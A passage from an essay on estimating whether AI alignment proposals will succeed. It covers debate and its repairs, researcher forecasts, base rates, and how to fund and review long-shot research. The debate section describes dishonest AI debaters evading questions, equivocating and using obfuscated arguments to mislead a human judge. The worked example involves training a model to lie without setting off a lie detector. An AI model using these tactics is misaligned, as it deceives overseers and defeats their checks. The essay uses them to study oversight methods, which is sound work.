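The 197 failures were not independent. The judges were surprised by how many people had converged on the same approaches, and they sorted about 90% of the entries into fewer than twenty families. If one counterexample defeats thirty versions of an idea, a forecaster has learned about only one idea. The standard was also extremely strict, because a single conceivable failure counted against an entry, as in Christiano's own method of building and breaking. The judges said such situations might or might not come up in practice, and they weren't even sure that the counterexample to compression was computationally possible. The contest is therefore good evidence that someone would find a counterexample to a new entry, but much weaker evidence that the entry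 would fail in a real system.

### Debate, broken and repaired

The history of debate, a proposal for aligning AI, can show what happens after someone finds a flaw. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue about a question while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The person doesn't have to understand the whole subject. If one system writes a long program and the other claims it contains a bug, they can narrow their dispute to a single line.

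The proposal included a theorem that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to short computations can reach the right answer on problems far too hard to solve directly (the class called PSPACE). But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people played the game. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know how the argument had developed since. When debaters kept returning to the same question, the researchers deducted part of their score for choosing where the debate went next.

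They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without factoring the number, and that may take longer than the age of the universe. Whichever range the judge examines will almost certainly contain no factor.

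Barnes and Christiano thought people could learn to spot this particular trick, but they could build arguments of the same kind for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then defends that claim with another, and so on. After enough steps, a dishonest debater has probably assumed several false things without knowing which they are.

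Researchers have since found two ways round the problem, both of which narrow the original claim. A 2024 protocol required debaters to write out the complete argument, which gave up much of the efficiency that had made debate attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the efficiency by changing the second debater's job. Alice divides her claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low.

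Alice can no longer benefit from a flaw that she can't find herself. Suppose one of her ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and Alice gains little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by about one point.

The main theorem depends on a condition called stability, which rules out arguments that small changes in the evidence could overturn. Even honest arguments lose if they fail this condition. The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the conditional probabilities of the parts instead of their separate probabilities. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and corrected the error.

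*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the method. Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a claim, and lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies on her list must be false entries. Bob can check ten at random and have about a 94% chance of finding one. If instead she lists 50 studies out of 99, a single false entry could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

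Their guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the 2025 one held only on average. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that simply answers questions, so further progress of this kind will require dropping that assumption.

Other objections concern the judge and the training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier theory studied how debaters should play before a known judge, and ignored how they would learn what convinces her. In some cases debaters can't learn the right answers by opposing each other, but make only a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. On some problems, a learner that would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts.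 If *d* is 20, a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could leave the model wrong in about 20%, give or take a constant factor.

Experiments have not settled whether debate helps real judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) observes that most of the encouraging results come from experiments where the judge could not see reference material that the debaters had. That handicap is artificial, and debate's advantage is harder to demonstrate without it.

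So the 2018 proposal, as written, failed for any debaters that could exist. The repaired version works in theory for arguments that don't depend on a few pieces of evidence, but we still don't know whether it can make a powerful model reliably honest. Predictions in 2018 that reviewers would find a serious flaw and that researchers would partly fix it would both have been right.

Fixing a proposal can also lead its author to doubt the idea it started from. In 2020 Abram Demski, then at MIRI, proposed "recursive quantilizers". A quantilizer picks at random from the best-rated few percent of a set of fairly safe options, because the highest rating may come from an error in the ratings. In Demski's version, the system also helps choose the ratings and the options. His first formal model had problems, and he published a corrected one within weeks. At the end of it, he listed further problems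 and said he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong thing to build on. An author who admits such doubts is more trustworthy than one who has an answer to everything, but admitting them isn't evidence that the proposal works.

### What researchers expect of the next proposal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expect nearly every current proposal to miss the same central difficulties. In a 2022 essay, Soares reviewed other researchers' plans one by one and argued that none addressed the hard part. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend to many new areas, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not. Yudkowsky adds that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure of a superhuman system could kill everyone, so a method developed on weak systems would have to work on a strong one at the first attempt. One defender of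 this view compared ordinary alignment work to making stronger steel for a bridge to the moon, which improves the steel but doesn't solve the problem that the moon moves.

Christiano was more optimistic in AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he gave at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance. He argued that most well-defined problems about algorithms either turn out to be impossible or can be solved with some years of work, and that few are solvable but extraordinarily hard. A few years without a solution is therefore weak evidence that none exists. He also thought things could go well in other ways: the problem might be easy, people might cope with it as it arose, or they might decline to build systems they knew to be dangerous. He stressed that his numbers were made up and would differ if the interviewers asked again.

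Shah, interviewed in the same series, also expected developers to find and fix problems as AI improved gradually. He estimated, very roughly, a 90% chance that advanced AI would not work against humanity and wipe it out, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. This forecast is about the overall outcome, so someone can accept it and still expect most individual proposals to fail.

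These researchers also disagree about what would count as success. In Christiano's account, MIRI wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned superhuman system. He would be satisfied if the next generation of intelligences started from at least as good a position as humans did. These different standards explain part of the difference between their probabilities.

Steven Byrnes (2023) took a third position on his own plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as the brain does, attaching positive or negative value to ideas. For example, a person who comes to love the moon will want to look at it and will oppose anyone who tries to blow it up. Byrnes proposes finding the pattern inside an AI system that represents "human flourishing" and giving that pattern a very high value.

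He raises many of the objections himself. The developers might pick out the pattern for people saying "human flourishing" in videos rather than the pattern for the concept itself. The concept might stop being coherent as the system learns more, and he doesn't know what the system would then care about. He says he has no strong reason to believe the plan would fail, but doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. By contrast, he understands Soares to be at least 90% confident that developers would not get anywhere close to the goal they intended.

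"I don't know" is a reasonable answer here, but it doesn't mean the plan has a 50% chance of working. If authors miss most of the fatal flaws in their own work, finding none in your own plan should raise a low estimate only slightly. Byrnes can justify a higher figure only with positive reasons to expect the plan to work, such as the comparison with human motivation. His standard for success also helps, since it requires a future much better than today's world, not the best possible one.

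### A base rate or a shared cause

The claim that all such proposals fail could mean that people have tried many and few worked, or that they fail for one reason, which will defeat the next one too. Soares mainly means the second. He can't be reporting how methods performed on superhuman AI, because nobody has tried any on it.

One way to tell a base-rate argument from object-level reasoning is to ask what would exempt a new proposal from the speaker's doubt. If only results could, the speaker is relying on a base rate. If the speaker names a difficulty the proposal would have to solve, that is object-level reasoning, and a reviewer can check whether the proposal solves it. This is like measuring whether a drug reaches the injured tissue before counting the earlier drugs that didn't.

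Most of the counterexamples in the 2022 contest have the same structure: simulating a person takes less computation than translating what the predictor knows, so training favours the simulator. This is limited evidence for a shared cause, because the judges built that assumption into the test. They asked for strategies that would work even if the simulator were far simpler and faster, or an argument that this could not happen. The contest therefore shows that many ideas fail if the assumption holds, but provides little evidence about how often it will hold. The evidence from debate is mixed. Evasion, ambiguity and looping had different causes and remedies, while obfuscation has constrained every later version.

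A shared cause of failure lowers the chance that at least one proposal works, even when each proposal's own chance stays the same. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that one deep difficulty defeats every current proposal. If it doesn't, 10% of them will work. Each proposal then has a 4% chance of working. If fifty proposals succeeded or failed independently at 4%, there would be an 87% chance that at least one worked. With the shared difficulty, that chance is only about 40%.

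It also limits what she can learn from an ordinary review. Suppose she catches 80% of the other fatal flaws but can't recognise the deep difficulty. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases, the proposal fails because of the difficulty in 600, and all of those pass her review. In the other 400, the proposal works in 40 and fails in 360, and she misses the flaw in 72 of those failures. So 712 cases pass, and the proposal works in 40 of them, or just under 6%. If she could establish that the difficulty isn't real, or that this proposal overcomes it, her credence would rise to 36%. If a day's work settled that question, it would achieve much more than another month of searching for ordinary mistakes.

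If she believes in the deep difficulty mainly because so many proposals have failed, she can't also use those failures to lower the 10%.

### Working one proposal through

Suppose a team proposes a lie detector for language models that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model gives an answer it represents as false. The researcher first sets an intermediate standard. An independent group will take a model released after the proposal and spend three months training it to lie without setting off the alarm. The detector meets the standard if it still catches 95% of the lies and raises few false alarms.

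That makes it a kind of defence, so the 44 defences that Carlini and his colleagues attacked are a reasonable reference class. Two survived, or about 5%. The class is small and the match is loose, so she uses a range from 2% to 10%.

She then reviews the proposal with two colleagues and finds no fatal flaw. She judges that this result raises the odds of success by a factor of 3 to 8. If such a review never finds a fatal flaw in a proposal that would work, her estimate implies that it catches between 67% and 88% of the fatal flaws in proposals of this kind.

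| Base rate | Review worth a factor of 3 | Review worth a factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% | 47% |

Her answer is therefore between 6% and 47%. A base rate of 5% and a factor of 5 would give 21%, but she has no good reason to report that figure without the range.

The base rate affects her estimate most. Raising it from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by 5.4, while moving the review from its lowest value to its highest multiplies them by 2.7. She needs a larger record to narrow the range for the base rate, and a hundred more cases would not be enough. If five detectors in a hundred survived, the base rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If 20 in 400 survived, that range would narrow to between 3% and 8%, and her final range would narrow to roughly 9% to 40%.

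Testing 400 detectors used to be impractical. Chen and colleagues' agents now propose and score about 150 methods for a single failure within two days, so other agents could retest hundreds of published detectors under equal conditions. The tests would have to include serious attacks, or they would measure only which detectors do well on a benchmark. A quick attack on the proposed detector would take even less work. The whole range of the estimate would fall to almost zero if the attack broke the detector beyond repair, while the estimate would rise but its range would stay wide if the detector survived.

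Passing the three-month test does not show that a detector will work on a system much more capable than its designers. The chance that it will is the chance of passing the test multiplied by the chance that the method carries over, given that it passed. There is no track record for estimating the second probability. Someone persuaded by Soares might put it at 5%, and someone persuaded by Christiano at 50%. With a 21% chance of passing the test, the first person gets about 1% and the second about 10%. This second probability affects the estimate of final success more than the base rate and the review combined.

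The most relevant test would be to run the detector, unchanged, on each new generation of models. Chen and colleagues' methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, but those models were far weaker than the systems that worry Soares. If the detector failed after two generations, Christiano would have to lower his estimate. Soares would have less reason to raise his if it kept working, because he expects methods to appear to work until the system becomes too capable for them.

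## Working on a proposal that will probably fail

A team could reasonably build the lie detector even if it gave the method only a 1% chance of working on AI far more capable than today's. Pursuing an idea means spending time or money on it, which doesn't require believing it will work. Whether it makes sense depends on the chance of success, what success would be worth, what the team would learn from failure, how much time and money the work would take, and what else the team could do. Apple's founders may have had as little as a 1-in-1,000 chance of enormous success, as Shulman suggested, but starting the company could still have been a good bet.

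### What a long shot is worth

Suppose a researcher can choose between a safe project and a long shot, each costing $600,000. The safe project has an 80% chance of a result worth $1 million, so its expected value is $800,000. The long shot has a 5% chance of a result worth $10 million, so its expected value is $500,000. On these figures, she should choose the safe project.

But a failed long shot may also be worth something. Suppose it would show clearly why the idea doesn't work and save other teams $400,000 that they would have spent on it. The expected value of the long shot is then

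0.05 × $10 million + 0.95 × $400,000 = $880,000

which makes it the better choice. Many failures teach much less than this. If a drug trial finds no benefit, the cause could be the drug, the dose or the choice of patients. If only half of the possible failures would have a clear cause, the total falls to $690,000 and the safe project wins again. So it can be worth paying for extra measurements, such as how much of the drug reached the injured tissue, that would explain a failure. She also has to publish the result, or the other teams will save nothing.

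She can improve the bet further by committing the money in stages. Leaving the lessons aside, spending $600,000 on a 5% chance of $10 million loses $100,000 on average. Suppose a $50,000 pilot would stop 80% of the proposals that are going to fail and none of those that will work. The long shot then has a 24% chance of passing the pilot, so the average total cost is $50,000 + 0.24 × $600,000, or $194,000, and the average gain is $306,000. The pilot also lowers the chance of success she needs to break even from 6% to about 1.8%.

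The estimated payoff, here $10 million, is often the least reliable number in the calculation. An enthusiastic author can justify almost any project by imagining a bigger payoff, and if the researcher chose this project because its payoff looked biggest, she has probably overestimated it.

### What a group gains from variety

If a funder backs 20 independent proposals with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

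A shared cause of failure lowers that figure, as it did for the fifty alignment proposals. The size of the drop depends on how many proposals share the cause. Suppose each proposal relies on an assumption that has a 25% chance of being true, and 20% of the proposals with a true assumption work. Each proposal then still has a 5% chance of working.

| The 20 proposals | Chance that at least one works |
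|---|---|
| Each relies on a different assumption | 64% |
| Four groups of five, with one assumption per group | 52% |
| Two groups of ten, with one assumption per group | 40% |
| All rely on the same assumption | 25% |

The expected number of successes is one in every row. Variety helps a funder who needs only one solution, because extra successes would be partly wasted. It doesn't help on average if each extra success is as valuable as the first.

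A funder who picks the highest-rated proposals can therefore choose badly. Suppose she already has ten proposals that rely on the same assumption. An eleventh that also relies on it, with a 5% chance of working, would raise her chance of at least one success by only half a percentage point, while an unrelated proposal with a 3% chance would raise it by 2.3 points.

### Kitcher's chemists

Researchers won't produce this variety if each chooses the most promising approach. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They agree that any one of them is more likely to find it by X-ray crystallography than by guessing and building models. In the example, they all use crystallography and still haven't found the structure.

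In one version of his model, a method's chance of success with *n* workers is

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance the method would have with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. If there are *N* workers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

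Suppose 20 chemists are trying to find a structure, *p* is 60% for crystallography and 30% for model building, and *k* is 0.3 for both. If all 20 use crystallography, their chance of success is 60%. The formula gives 11.2 as the best number of crystallographers, and if eleven use crystallography and nine build models, the chance rises to 86%. The nine add 28 percentage points by building models, compared with only two if they used crystallography.

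Kitcher then asks what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of getting it. If all 20 use crystallography, each has a 3% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model building would have nearly 8%. Others follow until 14 use crystallography and six build models. Each chemist then has about a 4% chance, and nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is 84%, almost as high as with the best split, although nobody was trying to help the group.

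This works because the first few people on a method make a large difference. But if a method needs many workers before it produces anything, the first person to switch gains nothing, and a large community can stay stuck on the leading approach. Kitcher's remedy is for the head of a laboratory to move the whole group at once. Small communities may be right to concentrate their effort, and in the example, three or fewer chemists should all use crystallography. The model assumes that everyone knows the probabilities and is equally skilled, so its exact numbers mean little for a real field.

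Kitcher's historical examples include Joseph Priestley and Alexander du Toit. Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly release, after nearly all other chemists had abandoned it. Du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks it was good for both fields that somebody persisted, though only du Toit's theory turned out to be right.

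Scientists already compete for something like Kitcher's prize, because they give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this custom as a way of dividing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The custom is best suited to problems where a second success adds little, as when two teams find the same structure.

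Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* (2018) describes the reasoning in terms of marginal contribution, the amount by which one more researcher raises a project's chance of success. In the example, the twentieth crystallographer adds 0.05 percentage points, while the first model builder adds nearly eight. Chemists who earned credit in proportion to their contributions would settle at the best split of eleven and nine. But rewarding only the first discovery gives researchers little reason to repeat each other's work, a serious drawback in fields where many reported successes are false.

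### Endorsing an idea without believing it

Fleisher objects that a researcher shouldn't have to want fame to make a rational choice that helps the group. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think its brightly coloured wings warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning hypothesis is more likely, but she takes up the signalling one because few people are working on it. She plans her research around it, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

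Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. Within her own field, a researcher who endorses a claim is ready to assert and defend it, uses it as a premise, plans research around it and stays committed when objections appear. She must not know the claim is false, and she must aim to help the field as a whole. She may endorse a claim she thinks is probably false, though she should not believe it.

Fleisher gives a theory extra weight once a researcher has endorsed it, so that she doesn't abandon a costly programme at the first bad result. That is reasonable, but it could keep her working on a failed idea for years. She can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which results would make her stop.

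In *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), Barnett asks how philosophers can sincerely defend views that many equally able colleagues reject. He suggests that a philosopher should hold the view that seems right to her when she sets aside who agrees or disagrees. She can be inclined towards a view in this sense while thinking it is probably false.

To show how a group can benefit from this, Barnett describes a team of five that answers logic problems by majority vote. One member, Vi, is right 90% of the time, and the others are each right 75% of the time, independently. If everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for her own answer, it is right 93% of the time, even though anyone who disagrees with Vi should expect Vi to be right. One member can copy Vi without changing the team's accuracy, but if a second does so, Vi's answer always wins and accuracy falls back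 to 90%. The advice changes when abilities differ widely, and *Six Roles for Inclination* notes that a player who is right 60% of the time should defer to one who is right 99% of the time.

The two attitudes suit different researchers. Barnett's fits someone who finds a proposal convincing but knows that most experts doubt it. Ellie doesn't find her theory more convincing than the alternative, so she needs Fleisher's.

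### Whether belief is worth its cost

Many people find it easier to spend years on an idea if they believe in it. Barnett thinks philosophers often argue more energetically and creatively for views that seem right to them. Endorsement without belief may not motivate people enough to sustain a long project.

Suppose belief makes the researcher with the long shot work harder, raising her chance of success from 5% to 6%. With a $10 million prize, the extra effort is worth $100,000. But belief may also lead her to explain away a failed pilot and spend the other $600,000 anyway. The pilot has about a 75% chance of failing, so if she does this after one in four failed pilots, belief costs her about $113,000 on average. These figures are illustrative, and someone who always stops after a failed pilot may well benefit from believing. The researcher should therefore agree with someone else on when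 to stop, before she becomes too attached to the idea to judge it.

Her belief can also harm other people. If she has talked herself into believing the proposal has a 60% chance of working, she will sincerely tell funders and colleagues 60%, and they may plan around it.

Advocacy without belief can mislead people too. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu compares academics with journalists, because both are pressured to publish, and links the incentives behind fake news to those in academic publishing. Fleisher answers the charge of insincerity in *A Defense of Endorsement*, arguing that endorsement can be sincere because it isn't deceptive. That is a good answer if everyone in the field knows that authors argue for theories they don't believe, but patients, journalists and funders may not know this. Ellie could avoid misleading them by stating in a sentence in her papers how likely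 she thinks the signalling theory is to be true and why she thinks it deserves more work.

### Reporting two numbers

A researcher can do the same for any proposal by reporting both of the estimates that Lewis recommended keeping. One is her independent impression, which the encyclopedia entry *independent impression* describes as the estimate she reaches before deferring to anyone. It can take account of other people's arguments, but not of the mere fact that they hold their opinions. The other is her all-things-considered credence, which takes account of that fact too. She might say that a proposal looks 40% likely to work to her, but that she would bet on it only at 15% because several well-informed colleagues doubt it.

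If people report only their all-things-considered credences, some opinions count more than once, as Adam's did in the oak example. The distortion grows when several people report in turn. Suppose three equally good reviewers have independent impressions of 60%, 20% and 20%. The first reports 60%. The second averages that with her own 20% and reports 40%. The third averages both reports with his own 20% and also reports 40%. A funder who averages the three reports gets 47%, but the average of the three impressions is 33%. The first reviewer's impression gets two-thirds of the weight in the funder's average, and the third's gets only one-ninth.

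People forming an independent impression should still correct for known faults in their own judgement. Barnett thinks, for example, that someone who learns she tends to overvalue elegant theories should correct for this even when she is setting other people's opinions aside. The correction makes her more accurate and still leaves plenty of room for disagreement, whereas if everyone deferred to everyone else, they would all end up with the same view.

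### Why researchers need a view of their own

People often tell new alignment researchers that they need a detailed inside view. Here the phrase means a person's own understanding of why a line of work should help, not a type of forecast. Some who give this advice accept that deferring to experts would often lead to truer beliefs. They still recommend an inside view because a researcher makes many small decisions every day and can't make them well without knowing what the work is meant to achieve.

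Suppose an experienced researcher tells a newcomer that the most valuable topic is making lie detectors harder to fool. Her short answer leaves out the particular kind of attack she has in mind and why it worries her. If he starts without understanding her reasons, he may have a 2% chance of producing anything useful, compared with 30% on another topic that he understands well. Even if he accepts that her topic is probably more valuable, it would have to be more than 15 times as valuable to be the better choice for him. If she can supervise him, he can work on her topic and learn her reasons as he goes.

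Advisers disagree about how much of this understanding people need. People tend to be more certain of their own views than they should be, and ten experienced researchers with incompatible plans can't all be right. A newcomer might give each plan a 10% chance of being right and still achieve more by fully adopting one than by spending a tenth of her time on each. Engineers and research assistants can do useful work without a detailed view of their own if someone who has one directs them.

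### Funding, reviewing and relying on a proposal

A funder needs to estimate how likely a proposal is to work, all things considered, along with the value of success, the cost, the value of a failure, and which assumptions the proposal shares with others. She can back the long shot with the cheap pilot if its chance of success is above 1.8%. Even someone who expects nearly every current alignment proposal to fail could support several on these grounds, provided they don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

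A reviewer helps the funder most by giving her independent impression, with her reasons and a list of what she checked. If she lowers her score because the idea is unpopular, and the funder then lowers it again for the same reason, they count its unpopularity twice. Barnett makes a similar point about a policy expert who likes a policy that most other experts think will do harm, and who has usually been wrong in such disagreements. On an advisory committee, the expert should argue for the policy so that the others can test his reasons, but if he were a governor deciding alone, he should veto it.

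People who have to rely on a result need a much higher chance of success. If relying on it brings a gain when it works and a loss when it fails, they should do so only if

chance that it works > loss / (loss + gain)

Suppose an AI company would save $1 million by replacing other safeguards with the lie detector, but would lose $99 million if the detector failed. The company should rely on the detector only if it is more than 99% likely to work. The estimate of 21% after a careful review was more than high enough to justify funding, but the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 376 before it could depend on the detector. If the company also kept the other safeguards, it would lose less from a failure and could start using the detector sooner.

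The same person may need both standards. In another of Barnett's examples, 50 doctors treat and study the same illness. Forty-five of them think drug X works better, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. In past disagreements like this, the majority was right nine times in ten. Barnett concludes that Holly should prescribe X to her patients and study Y in her research. If her trials show that Y works better, all 50 doctors can start prescribing it.
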